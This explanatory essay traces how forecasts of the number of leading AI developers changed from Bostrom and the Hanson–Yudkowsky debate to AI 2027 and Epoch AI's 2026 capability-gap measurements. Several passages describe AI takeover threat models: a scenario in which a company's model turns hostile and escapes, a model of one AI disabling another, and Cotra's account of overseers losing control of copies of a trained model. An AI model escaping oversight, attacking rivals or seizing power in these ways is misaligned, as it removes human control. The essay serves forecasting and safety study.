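# How forecasts of the number of leading AI developers have changed since 2022

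## What forecasts of AI concentration predict

Forecasts of AI concentration predict how many developers will build the most capable AI systems, how far apart those developers will be, and whether one will dominate. Much of the influential writing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 predicted that a single project would pull far ahead. Several companies have instead stayed within months of each other, and some forecasters have changed their expectations. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional US company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months. The same team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compares the scenario with actual events and estimates the real lead among the top US companies at 0 to 2 months.

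The number of developers matters because it changes the risks. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a very close race could be more dangerous because the companies do not trust one another. He also thought that several centres of power could check each other. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for having many AIs with a thought experiment in which each new advanced AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it shares those values, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will side with humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, provided that the AIs rarely fight long wars that endanger humans.

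### Terms

The frontier means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the developers that make them. A developer's lead, or its follower's lag, is the time the follower needs to match what the leader could already do, usually measured in months. A capability gap is the difference in ability between two developers' models on the same date.

The research group Epoch AI measures gaps between models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI has reported that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress accelerates, the same four-month lag will correspond to a larger gap in points.

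In a unipolar outcome, one project or actor ends up far more powerful than all others, while in a multipolar outcome several keep comparable power. Both terms describe the final distribution of power, so an industry with one clear leader today could still reach a multipolar outcome.

The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom added that a singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals. Twenty competing AI companies under one effective world government would therefore be part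 of a singleton.

A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Grace (2014) hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the idea, *Superintelligence 7*, in which one participant proposed the US monopoly on atomic bombs just after the Second World War as a possible case. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace commented that the United States might have dominated the world that way, but that a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard. The same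 doubt applies to an AI company inside a powerful state.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Definitions of when it starts vary slightly. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts the start at roughly the full automation of coding, or at AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a person can). Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but his 80th percentile is ten years or slightly more. How much a one-month lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts.

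### Three questions

Arguments about AI concentration often shift between three questions: how many developers are near the frontier now, how many will be near it when AI automates AI research, and whether one actor will end up in control. Measurement can answer the first. The second requires a forecast about an industry over some years, and the third also involves governments, armies and possibly the AI systems themselves.

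*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI Futures Project scenario by Steven Veld, begins in 2027 with OpenBrain one month ahead of two equal rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. By the summer OpenBrain's lead is growing, partly because Elaris has chosen not to use a faster but less transparent way for its models to reason. The two rivals merge in October. OpenBrain's best model then turns out to be probably hostile to its makers, and the US government orders the company to shut it down. In November the President uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing capacity to Elaris. In under a year, the three nearly equal companies have been reduced to one US project, run by a company that started out behind.

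The story shows that companies a month apart could later be reduced to one leading developer, and that the number can fall through mergers and government orders as well as through one company pulling far ahead technically. Because it is fiction, it isn't evidence that any of this is likely. If Elaris had made a different safety decision, or someone else had been President, the same three companies might have reached automated research at about the same time.

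The single US project in Veld's story also doesn't end up in control of everything. Three AIs, one of them Chinese and another the escaped OpenBrain model, agree to split the resources of space 50–25–25. They design a fourth AI to enforce the agreement, and it comes to run on most of the world's AI chips. It is debatable whether this outcome is multipolar, since the enforcer looks much like one of Bostrom's singletons.

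Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a more formal way to see why a short lag leaves control open. Their simplest model has two AIs that pursue their own goals, and four durations: takeoff time, the lag between the two takeoffs, the time an AI needs to plan and carry out a disabling attack, and the time it needs to prepare a defence. The leader can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower is safe after the lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a short condition for a unipolar outcome:

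attack time < lag + defence time

Some made-up values, in days, show how little the lag determines when it stands alone.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 35 | unipolar |
| 30 | 90 | 75 | 105 | unipolar |
| 30 | 90 | 30 | 60 | multipolar |
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 | unipolar |

Three of the rows have a lag of one month, but their outcomes differ. In the last row the two AIs are tied, and the attacker still wins because defence takes longer than attack.

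The model makes the strong assumptions that an attack always works against an unfinished defence and that the AIs cannot bargain, though they do bargain in Veld's scenario. Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. Takeoff speed also affects the outcome indirectly, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect very advanced AIs to need less time for both attack and defence. If attack time shrinks to a week or two, a one-month lag is enough to decide the outcome.

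Control could also concentrate without any attack. In his conversation with Filan, Lifland suggested that a government with a favourite company might let it crush its competitors even when their models are about equally good. He also thought that a leader might buy chips from its rivals, because better AI makes each chip worth more to the leader than to the seller. He was unsure how strong these winner-take-all effects would be, and he still considered three companies much better than one in terms of concentration of power. But he argued that if the AIs do what people want, the most important factors are who controls them and who sets the rules, rather than how many AIs there are.

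### Companies, countries or models

The number of leaders in AI depends on whether one counts countries or companies. According to Epoch AI, US developers made every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to at least the end of 2025, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one company to another. A forecast in early 2023 that one leader would stay in front would therefore have been correct only if it referred to countries.

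The count also depends on the cut-off for being "near the frontier". If it means within six months, the best Chinese developer has on average fallen just short. A twelve-month limit would usually include it, doubling the number of countries at the frontier.

A third possible unit is the independently trained model. In Veld's scenario, Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's Agent-2, and the Chinese company DeepCent adapts it and releases it under a new name. The race then has four companies but three independent lines of models. Later, more than a dozen governments run copies of a single leaked AI. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, also makes the new model depend on the other, but more loosely.

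This unit matters to the argument for safety in numbers because the thought experiment with the ten percent chance works only if that chance is independent for each AI. A hundred copies of one model probably share its values, good or bad, so they would protect humanity little more than a single AI would. Even separately trained models might fail in the same way if their developers use similar methods. Lifland said he was quite uncertain how far success or failure at alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) would be correlated across companies.

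### What counts as a revision

To say that a forecast has changed, one needs the same forecaster or the same question at two dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains a clean example, though about dates rather than concentration. In about three months Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecaster, the statistic and the milestone all stayed the same. (The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.)

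Several newspapers, including The Guardian, made this comparison incorrectly when they covered the same group. They compared 2027, the year the team had thought most likely for AGI, with the output of a newer model that used median settings, and they presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. A most likely year can fall well before a median, because a long tail of late dates pulls the median later. The AI Futures Project then published a record showing that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, while Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Each shifted by between two and four years, but comparing the 2027 in the scenario's title with Lifland's 2035 would suggest a shift of eight.

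The lead estimates of 3–9 months and 0–2 months are comparable because the same team was judging the same quantity. But the correction applies to a prediction about 2025, and a team can misjudge the current lead without changing its view of 2030. Lifland reported a change in outlook in August 2026, when he told Filan that his team considered a close race more likely than it had when writing the scenario.

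Other scenarios need more caution when read as forecasts. Veld's story has a different lead author and follows the consequences of a chosen premise, although its introduction says it "stands to reason" that several companies will keep competing for the lead. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's major scenario of 2026, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the number of developers in it is not a revised forecast.

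Forecasting platforms can keep a question's wording fixed for years, but the people who answer it change, so some of the movement in a forecast may come from a change in the crowd. A difference between two groups of authors is even weaker evidence of a change in opinion. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that he thought an eventual singleton more likely than not. Years later, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote that the odds depend on how long attacks and defences take. New evidence could explain that contrast, but so could the writers' different starting views.

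## Expectations before ChatGPT of one runaway project, and who disagreed

The best-known argument that one AI project would leave all others behind comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the time by which the second project trails the first. If takeoff is shorter than this lag, the first project completes it before the second begins, and is for a time the only superintelligent power. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat a version of this comparison as the natural first thought on the subject, and refine it using attack and defence times.

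### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff improbable, for a reason he put into a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which the AI supplies more of the design effort than its makers and the rest of the world combined. After that point, every improvement to the AI adds to the effort behind the next one.

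In one of his illustrations, an AI's ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and the AI keeps getting easier to improve as it gets better. The first doubling after the crossover takes seven and a half months, and the AI is a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after the crossover. Under the same equation, a follower on the same path but one month behind has grown about 25-fold by then, and one six months behind has not quite quadrupled. This result depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential, and a follower with a fixed lag stays at a fixed fraction of the leader's ability.

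To estimate the usual lag between rivals, Bostrom listed six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, with a very approximate gap between the first country to develop each one and the second.

| Technology | First | Lag of the other (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
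| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States | 60 |

He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years were typical, but of the six lags in the table, three are four months or less and the other three are at least three years. Spying and published information often helped the country that was behind.

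Earlier lags were much longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Large software projects would have been a better comparison still, but he found it hard to give clear lags for them because companies release software in instalments and rival products do different things. His evidence about AI companies therefore came mostly from two governments' bomb and rocket programmes.

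He thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten the lags between projects, but only to a limited extent. Some projects have better staff or happen to choose a better approach, and a rival that can see exactly what the leader is doing may still need many months to switch approaches.

Bostrom judged from these two durations that two projects were highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thought projects might or might not overlap in a moderate takeoff, and that several would probably advance in parallel in a slow one.

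Bostrom then pointed out that two projects can overlap during takeoff and still end it far apart. If takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and the leader starts six months before the follower, the leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, while the follower reaches its crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thought this would be enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. He compared the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the distance between them grows when the first one reaches the top and starts down the far side.

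Bostrom also discussed imitation, which helps followers catch up with the leader. But he suspected that this effect might weaken as the gap grows, because a follower who is far enough behind may no longer understand the leader's methods or have the technology to use them. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

A project with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States didn't use its atomic monopoly to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to hold back less than a government would, because a single unified agent doesn't have to worry, as a group of conspirators does, that a smaller group within it will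 push out the rest.

He left open how large the winning project would be. He couldn't rule out a lone hacker, but he also expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. He thought a single project was likely to win, which is different from predicting a single company.

Bostrom based his estimate of the lags between projects on fairly limited historical evidence, and his estimate of the length of takeoff on reasoning about a kind of machine that nobody had built. A close race among today's companies doesn't refute his argument, since lags of a few months fall within his historical range and, if takeoff lasted weeks, would still let one project finish before the next began. Someone who wanted to reject his conclusion in 2014 had to argue mainly about the speed of takeoff, and most of his critics did.

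### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued for a more sudden version in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team combines its own insights with published ones to build an AI that can rewrite its own program. At first the programmers do much of the work. Once the AI understands AI theory as well as they do, it can redesign everything that contributes to its own improvement, including how it searches for improvements. Yudkowsky expected the AI's abilities to jump sharply at about that point, and called this "FOOM".

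A rapid rise wouldn't produce a single winner if the improvements spread to everyone, so Yudkowsky also had to explain why they wouldn't spread. He observed that the AI programs of 2008 did not share what they had learned. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a body of processed knowledge to plug into a new system. Even two copies of the same program would form different concepts if they learned separately, which would make it hard to share knowledge between them. Sharing would be harder still between programs with different designs. An AI's improvements would therefore stay with that AI, and so would the further improvements they made possible.

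He accepted that this could change and said it was up to his critics to show how. Distillation has since turned out to be one way, and it works even between models with different internal designs.

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. His real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext (the linked text on which the web would be based). Although it was years ahead of almost everyone else in computing, the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and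 it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a big community of makers and users. If that also holds for AI, a team in a basement will lack most of the insights it needs, however brilliant its central idea.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry beats the rest. In his view, the gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make future wins easier (cumulative advantage), and smaller when information leaks or when competitors share standards and rely on one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes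 an input to its next round of work. He considered recursivity and cumulative advantage the most important factors, and thought they explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in teams of people with tools.

They also disagreed about which past events to learn from, a choice that largely determines the forecast because there are so few cases. Hanson counted three great accelerations, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost entirely, while farming and industry spread much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Edinburgh gained some advantage from industrializing early but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky preferred the origins of life and of human minds as comparisons, but Hanson saw no reason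 to accept them.

Hanson estimated that an AI which went from insignificance to world domination in a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. He found this wildly out of line with what growth economists and most AI researchers expected. Yudkowsky said he had something slower in mind, with perhaps some years of work before the critical point, and that a rise lasting two years would be enough for his argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years.

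Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was certain. In the 2011 debate Hanson said that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on it. Yudkowsky called Hanson by far the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion and saw no obvious second. This suggests that few people were arguing the other side in detail, although many others did not take superintelligence seriously. A blogger at Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

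### Gradual takeoff and many AI services

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, accepted his reasoning about takeoff and lag but put more emphasis on the slow case. They thought a slow takeoff would be more likely to lead to a highly multipolar outcome, because a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI for many uses and competitors would have time to catch up. They weren't sure this would be better overall, but they noted that it would keep something closer to the existing balance of power.

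Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was already sceptical of a runaway project in 2014, when he joined Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One question was how much a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to improve to outcompete the world. Christiano noted that even if the team became 10,000 times more productive, it would have only a modest share of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

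He did see one way for a small company to win. If AI research grew from a tiny share of the economy's value to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. But the change would have to be fast and take everyone else by surprise, which he thought fairly unlikely. Without very rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

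Christiano (2018) argued more fully in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, with nearly as much effect on economic growth and military power. A project that reached the next level would therefore be competing against a world full of AIs almost as good as its own, rather than the unaided humans of 2018.

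Christiano called this a slow takeoff, by which he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output normally takes decades to double, so his slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards, and he expected the main changes to take only a few years. It would probably count as moderate by Bostrom's definitions, meaning that it could lead to either one dominant project or several competing ones.

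The main dispute was whether AI would make a sudden jump in general ability. Believers in a fast takeoff often cited the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are broadly similar although only humans have built a technological civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, and that progress looked sudden when it started to favour a similar ability in our ancestors. But AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

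Smooth progress across an industry makes a lone winner less likely but still possible, since one company could stay a year ahead throughout. It mainly rules out the case in which a project goes from ordinary to unbeatable before anyone else notices.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Christiano succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist. Hanson had expected the first powerful AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the best argument. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds online in September 2021, and Yudkowsky remained unconvinced.

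In 2019 Eric Drexler, another Oxford researcher, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a limited range of tasks. One might propose designs for new AI models, another run the experiments and a third check the results. Together they could automate AI research and greatly speed it up without any system having to rewrite itself. Drexler also argued that a world well supplied with such services could defend itself against a hostile superintelligent agent that appeared later.

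Yudkowsky had considered and rejected a similar picture in 2008, while trying to summarise Hanson's views. He doubted that anyone could build an AI to do a human's job in biology research without giving it general abilities that would carry over to many other jobs. On this point, the general-purpose models of the 2020s look more like what Yudkowsky expected, even though several companies make them. Drexler's argument is also more about the number of AI systems than the number of owners, since one company could run all the services.

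### Kokotajlo's argument for a winner in a slow takeoff

By 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, often heard that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of one runaway project was out of date. Critics argued that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, so none could take over. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepted the gradualists' premise, assuming that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to.

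He first claimed that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples was the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. Another was that by 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. So a 30-year lead would have been decisive. If technology moves 10 times faster, the same advantage takes a lead of three years, and if it moves 100 times faster, about four months.

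Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get that far ahead without out-innovating everyone else. He imagined projects that each make discoveries and choose whether to publish them. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the leader is whichever project has the most secret discoveries. To keep adding to its lead, it needs to discover only a little more than its nearest rival.

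For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets and stay funded. Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because they would involve much the same people and institutions as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but did not build a bomb until four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its technology at home during the Industrial Revolution, but he thought that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project does. He also assumed that investors, parent companies or governments would fund a project for about five years without demanding profits, as Google's parent company was doing for DeepMind at roughly a billion dollars a year.

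Kokotajlo sketched how this might happen. The leading AI companies attract huge investments or pass into state ownership, and then stop publishing. The first company is a year ahead of the second. Spying and leaks cut the lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he compared six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At the speeds he had originally assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his threshold of 30. The scenario depends on progress having accelerated beyond that assumption.

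Others might form a coalition and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted they would succeed, because sharing research is harder than restricting trade. Even a successful coalition would amount to another large project, which might gain the advantage itself.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and recommended against including the essay in a review of the year's best posts. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If research speeds up mostly because of discoveries that everyone can use, the lead in time shrinks. When everyone works ten times faster, rivals need less than four months to match a stock of secrets that would have taken them three years at the old pace.

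His first step, that a shorter lead is enough when progress speeds up, still holds if one accepts the history. But a project's lead also tends to shrink as progress speeds up. If the lead it needs and the lead it has shrink in proportion, faster progress alone leaves the odds of pulling far enough ahead about where they were in the twentieth century, when no country did so. The argument then depends on whether AI companies can keep secrets better than industrial economies could, and on how much of the important research one company does. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

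The exchange also narrowed Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano, who thought it quite possible that a major country would pull ahead and win a war, but much less likely that a company would. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for instance by using advanced AI to lobby. His arguments about compounding advantage appear in a different form in later forecasts.

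### OpenAI's Charter and the stories of 2022

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, also contains traces of the single-leader picture. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

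This promise is easiest to apply when one project is clearly in front. If four companies are a few months apart and all expect to succeed within two years, each would meet the condition, and the Charter doesn't specify which should help which. But OpenAI's stated reason for the promise was the fear that a competitive race late in development would leave too little time for safety. It evidently thought a close race was possible and wanted a way out of it. Because the clause is a plan for one contingency, it is weak evidence about which outcome OpenAI considered likely.

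In the summer before ChatGPT, two researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote detailed scenarios about a fictional company called Magma. In Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022), Magma trains a powerful model called Alex, largely by rewarding it for behaviour that people rate highly. Magma then uses many copies of Alex to do research, which speeds up progress, and the people in charge gradually lose their ability to understand or stop what the copies are doing. Holden Karnofsky used the same company in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022). In his scenario, Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within about a year and has a little time to make it safe before someone else deploys a similar system.

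These stories are less of a prediction than they may seem. Cotra wanted to show how an ordinary training method could produce a dangerous AI, which is easier to follow with one company and one model. She also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and Karnofsky's Magma has to hurry because others are close behind. But focusing on one company affects which problems come up. A company that is ahead can consider how to use its lead to improve safety, while a company tied with three others first has to consider what they will do.

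### How dominant the single-project view was

Nobody surveyed opinion on this question regularly before 2022. The closest substitutes are a 2020 poll on the forum LessWrong and a 2021 survey that asked researchers about several kinds of AI catastrophe. The texts are a rougher guide to opinion, and the views in them change over time.

From 2008 to about 2014, a single runaway project was the most fully developed scenario among people who took superintelligence seriously, and Hanson was its one prominent opponent. After 2014 the opposition grew. When Kokotajlo defended a version of the idea in 2019, he presented himself as arguing against a common view in his own circle, and he said the idea's probability could easily be below one half. The expectation of one dominant project was therefore already losing support several years before ChatGPT.

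Most of this debate was about the speed of takeoff. Views on the number of leading projects usually followed from views on speed, and hardly anyone directly forecast how many companies would be at the frontier in a year such as 2025. Hanson expected brain emulations, Drexler described a large collection of specialised services, and Christiano wrote about acceleration across the whole economy. None of them described a handful of companies selling similar general-purpose models a few months apart. Kokotajlo's 2019 sketch came closer, with a few heavily funded companies and a one-year gap between first and second, although he used it to argue that one of them might win.

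## Measured gaps between AI developers since 2022

Several research groups and two government institutes now regularly measure how far apart AI developers are. By most of their measures, two US companies are close together at the top, and the best Chinese and open-weight models are one to ten months behind. Much of that range comes from which tests the groups choose and how they define catching up.

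### Turning scores into months

A single test can't track the frontier for long. Epoch AI found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. The ECI gets round this by placing models and tests on the same scale. Each AI model has an ability score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

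expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in ability changes the score a lot. Epoch set the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150.

One way to convert a gap in points into months is to divide it by the rate at which frontier models gain points. Epoch AI estimated that frontier models had gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 a month. At that rate, a follower 8 points behind is about 6.4 months behind. The other way is to count the months since a leading model first passed the follower's score.

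Epoch's figures for early 2026 seem to contradict this, because they show a gap of 8 points but a lag of only four months. Scores from the last day in that analysis, 28 May 2026, help to explain the discrepancy. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model, scored 159.4. At 1.25 points a month, the gap of 7.8 points comes to 6.2 months. The frontier first passed 151.6 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so counting from that date gives almost the same lag, 6.3 months.

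The four-month figure uses a looser definition of catching up. Because each score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to the result of the division.

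Under the looser rule, less certain scores make the lag look shorter, because uncertainty makes a tie harder to rule out. Six months is the better estimate of the most likely lag, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

The scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In data from September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0. The gap between them had grown from 7.8 points to 10.7, and dividing it by the trend rate would now give about nine months. Counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro still gives 6.3 months, because it remains the first model to score above Kimi K2.6. The date method is less sensitive to such revisions, but its result can jump by months when two models have nearly equal scores.

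The same gap in points also represents less time than it used to. At the end of 2023, no other company had a model within five points of GPT-4. Epoch's newest trend lines rise by 6 points a year for models of that generation and by 14 a year for the later reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A five-point gap therefore equals ten months of progress at the older rate, but just over four months at the newer one.

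### The leading US companies

GPT-4 had the longest lead of the period. Epoch AI found that it stayed at the top of the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024. In late 2023, the latest data therefore supported predictions of a single dominant company. Seventeen models then led in turn up to June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

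The lead changed companies less often than that median suggests, because new OpenAI models often overtook older OpenAI models. By the September 2026 scores, OpenAI led from September 2024 to March 2025, from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 to June 2026. Google led between these periods, for less than a month each time, and Anthropic took the lead in June 2026.

OpenAI's measured lead depended heavily on the date and on whether near-equal scores counted as ties. On 17 November 2025, the best rival model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.13 points below o3, which OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI therefore led by seven months on a strict comparison, but by just over three months if scores within one point of each other count as equal. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, which ended OpenAI's lead.

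The table below applies both methods to Epoch's September scores for each company's best model as of 13 August 2026. The rate is 14 points a year, and the date method uses the strict comparison.

| Company | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Lag by rate (months) | Lag by date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
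| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were within one point of each other. Google, xAI and Meta trailed them by about as much as the best Chinese companies did. The order within this second group is very uncertain, since the scores typically have a margin of error of about two points either way. Google's score also comes from Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models.

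The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 0 to 2 month gap between the top US companies fits early 2026 quite well. In February, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google and Anthropic were both a little over two months behind OpenAI by the date method. Six months later, the estimate still fitted Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google had fallen further behind. A count of companies within three months of the leader would have dropped from three to two.

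Developers are closer together in ratings based on human preference. On the Arena website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Stanford HAI (2026) reported in its AI Index that four companies were within 25 rating points of one another in March: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). A 22-point lead, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, means that voters choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

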